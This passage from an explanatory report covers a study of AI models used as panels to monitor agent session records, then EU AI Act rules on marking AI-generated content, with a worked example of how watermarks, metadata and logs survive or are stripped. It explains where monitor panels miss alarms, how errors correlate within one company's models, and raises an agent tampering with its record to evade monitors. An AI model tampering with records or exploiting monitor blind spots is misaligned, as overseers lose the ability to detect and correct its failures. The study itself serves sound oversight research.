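The gains in Apollo's test were small, though. Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference ratings, which rose to 0.91 with GPT-5.5 added and 0.92 with Gemini 3.1 Pro added as well. The three models together cost $0.89 a session, compared with $0.42 for Opus 4.8 alone. The researchers picked the best combinations using the same sessions they report results for, so the true gains are probably even smaller.

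Averaging can also cancel a correct alarm. In the first session in the table, the recommended trio's average score is 6, so with an alarm threshold of 7 it would miss what GPT-5.5 catches alone. In the second session, the trio's average is 3.7, which avoids GPT-5.5's false alarm. An operator who lets any one monitor raise the alarm would catch the problem in the first session but get the false alarm in the second.

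The best combinations always used models from different companies. Apollo measured how far each model's rating was from the reference and found that these errors correlated at up to 0.78 between Claude models and at 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no such pattern. Some of the correlation may come from the reference ratings, since a wrong reference makes every monitor look wrong in the same direction. AI models also produced the reference ratings, but they had been told what failure had been inserted, and the researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 ratings they checked by hand.

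All 16 monitors read the same record, and Apollo told each one what type of failure to look for. None of the agents was trying to hide anything. The study therefore measures how differently the models judge the same evidence. A mixed panel might do worse against an agent that had tampered with the record.

### Marks on AI-generated content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output as AI-generated, and requires those who use the systems to label deepfakes and some published texts. These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

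The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission (2026) took comments on the second draft until 30 March before publishing the final version on 10 June. The Commission intended it as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its first section covers the marking and detection of audio, images, video and text.

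Providers can attach metadata to a file to record where its content came from, and they can add a watermark to the content itself. They can also log everything their system produces, or just a fingerprint of each item (a short code calculated from it), and look up a suspicious item later. Someone who checks for all of these is running parallel checks, because finding any one of them is enough to identify the content as AI-generated.

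Metadata is the easiest mark to lose, because a screenshot or an upload to a website that strips metadata can remove it while leaving the picture intact. A watermark survives this because it is in the pixels. If heavy editing damages the watermark, the metadata can still help, provided the editing program has kept it.

Suppose people post 1,000 AI images, each marked with both metadata and a watermark. Reposting removes only the metadata from 600 of them, editing destroys only the watermark in 30, and redrawing with an image generator removes both from 50. The other 320 keep both marks. A metadata check finds 350 images, a watermark check finds 920, and the two together find 950. The metadata check adds only 30 images to what the watermark check finds, because the other 320 images that keep their metadata also keep their watermark.

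The 50 redrawn images are the ones someone is most likely to have altered on purpose. A log could still match them, because it puts nothing in the file that an evader could remove, and a redrawn picture usually has to resemble the original to be useful to the evader. But the match has to allow for changes, and a looser match will more often confuse an AI image with a genuine photograph of the same scene. Logs of text have the same weakness, which may be why the retrieval method did worse on Wikipedia passages.

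A platform could also look for traces of watermark removal. This might catch some redrawn images that match nothing in any log, but it risks flagging innocent edits.

Metadata, watermarks and logs all depend on the provider. If someone makes an image with an open model on their own computer and leaves the marking off, all three are missing, and since nothing was removed, there are no traces of removal.
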